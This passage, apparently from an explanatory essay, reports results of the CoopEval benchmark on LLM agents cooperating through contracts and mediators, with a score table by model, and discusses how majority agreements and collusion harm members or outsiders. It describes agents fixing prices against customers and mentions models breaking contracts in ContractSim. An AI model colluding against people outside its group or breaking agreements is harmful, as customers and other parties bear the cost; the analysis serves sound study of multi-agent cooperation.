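Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated play and a full enough history can each support cooperation in equilibrium, so theory alone doesn't explain these gaps. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under all of them. The models seem to have handled reputation especially badly. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. The results got worse when the history also included what a partner's earlier partners had done.

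In most of the games, players unanimously approved at least one proposed mediator or contract 70% to 90% of the time. Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a mediator that would have helped them. Once a contract was in place, players had a much simpler choice. In the public goods game, for example, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good for a player as defecting, whatever the others did.

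The averages hide large differences between the models.

| Model | Score with mediators | Score with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 85% | 114% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 87% | 106% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen | 58% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% |

A score above 100% means that a model earned more than it would have if everyone had simply cooperated. A contract can produce such a score by moving points from one player to another, so part of Gemini's gain came from the other players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's score under contracts is uncertain by 29 percentage points either way. Even so, an owner should look at their own agent's result as well as the group's.

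CoopEval ran each combination of models only three times, so its averages are more reliable than any single match. Its models are also older than those that broke contracts in ContractSim. It doesn't test whether agents would keep such agreements voluntarily, because the game itself moves the points and carries out the mediator's decisions.

### When members or outsiders lose

A group that decides by majority can make a member worse off. Suppose members A to D vote that E alone must pay into a shared fund. They gain 4 each and E loses 6, so the vote passes and the group's total rises by 10. If each of the four also pays E 2, all five gain 2. Requiring every member's consent would force the majority to offer compensation like this, though it would also bring back each member's veto.

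The harm can also fall on people outside the group. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation may be undesirable when the agents disregard everyone else's interests, as in collusion. They describe one of their games, the Traveler's Dilemma, as two sellers setting prices. Each seller gets 2 points if both charge $2, and 5 points if both charge $5. CoopEval counts both charging $5 as full cooperation, but it doesn't include the payoffs of the customers, who would pay the higher price. In Ogbo and colleagues' model, firms also gain by agreeing to use different technologies so that they compete less, and the measure of social welfare covers only the firms.

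The same agreement can therefore be productive or harmful, depending on where the gain comes from. Suppose the five agents' fund doubles and each member gains 10 points. The pledge creates 50 points if the fund doubled by paying for a useful tool, but nothing if the agents used it to overcharge customers by 50. A marketplace operator who tracks only the agents' payoffs can't distinguish the two cases.

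Commitments between members of a group make collusion harder to stop, because each has promised the others to go along with it. Heim argues that a whistleblower who reports her organisation's wrongdoing to outsiders steps outside the group and no longer shares responsibility for what it does. She may be doing the right thing even though she breaks the rules of membership, and the other members may still rebuke her for it. A marketplace that enforced every agreement between agents would penalise an agent for reporting a price-fixing deal. To avoid this, it would have to refuse to enforce such deals and let any member leave one without paying compensation.
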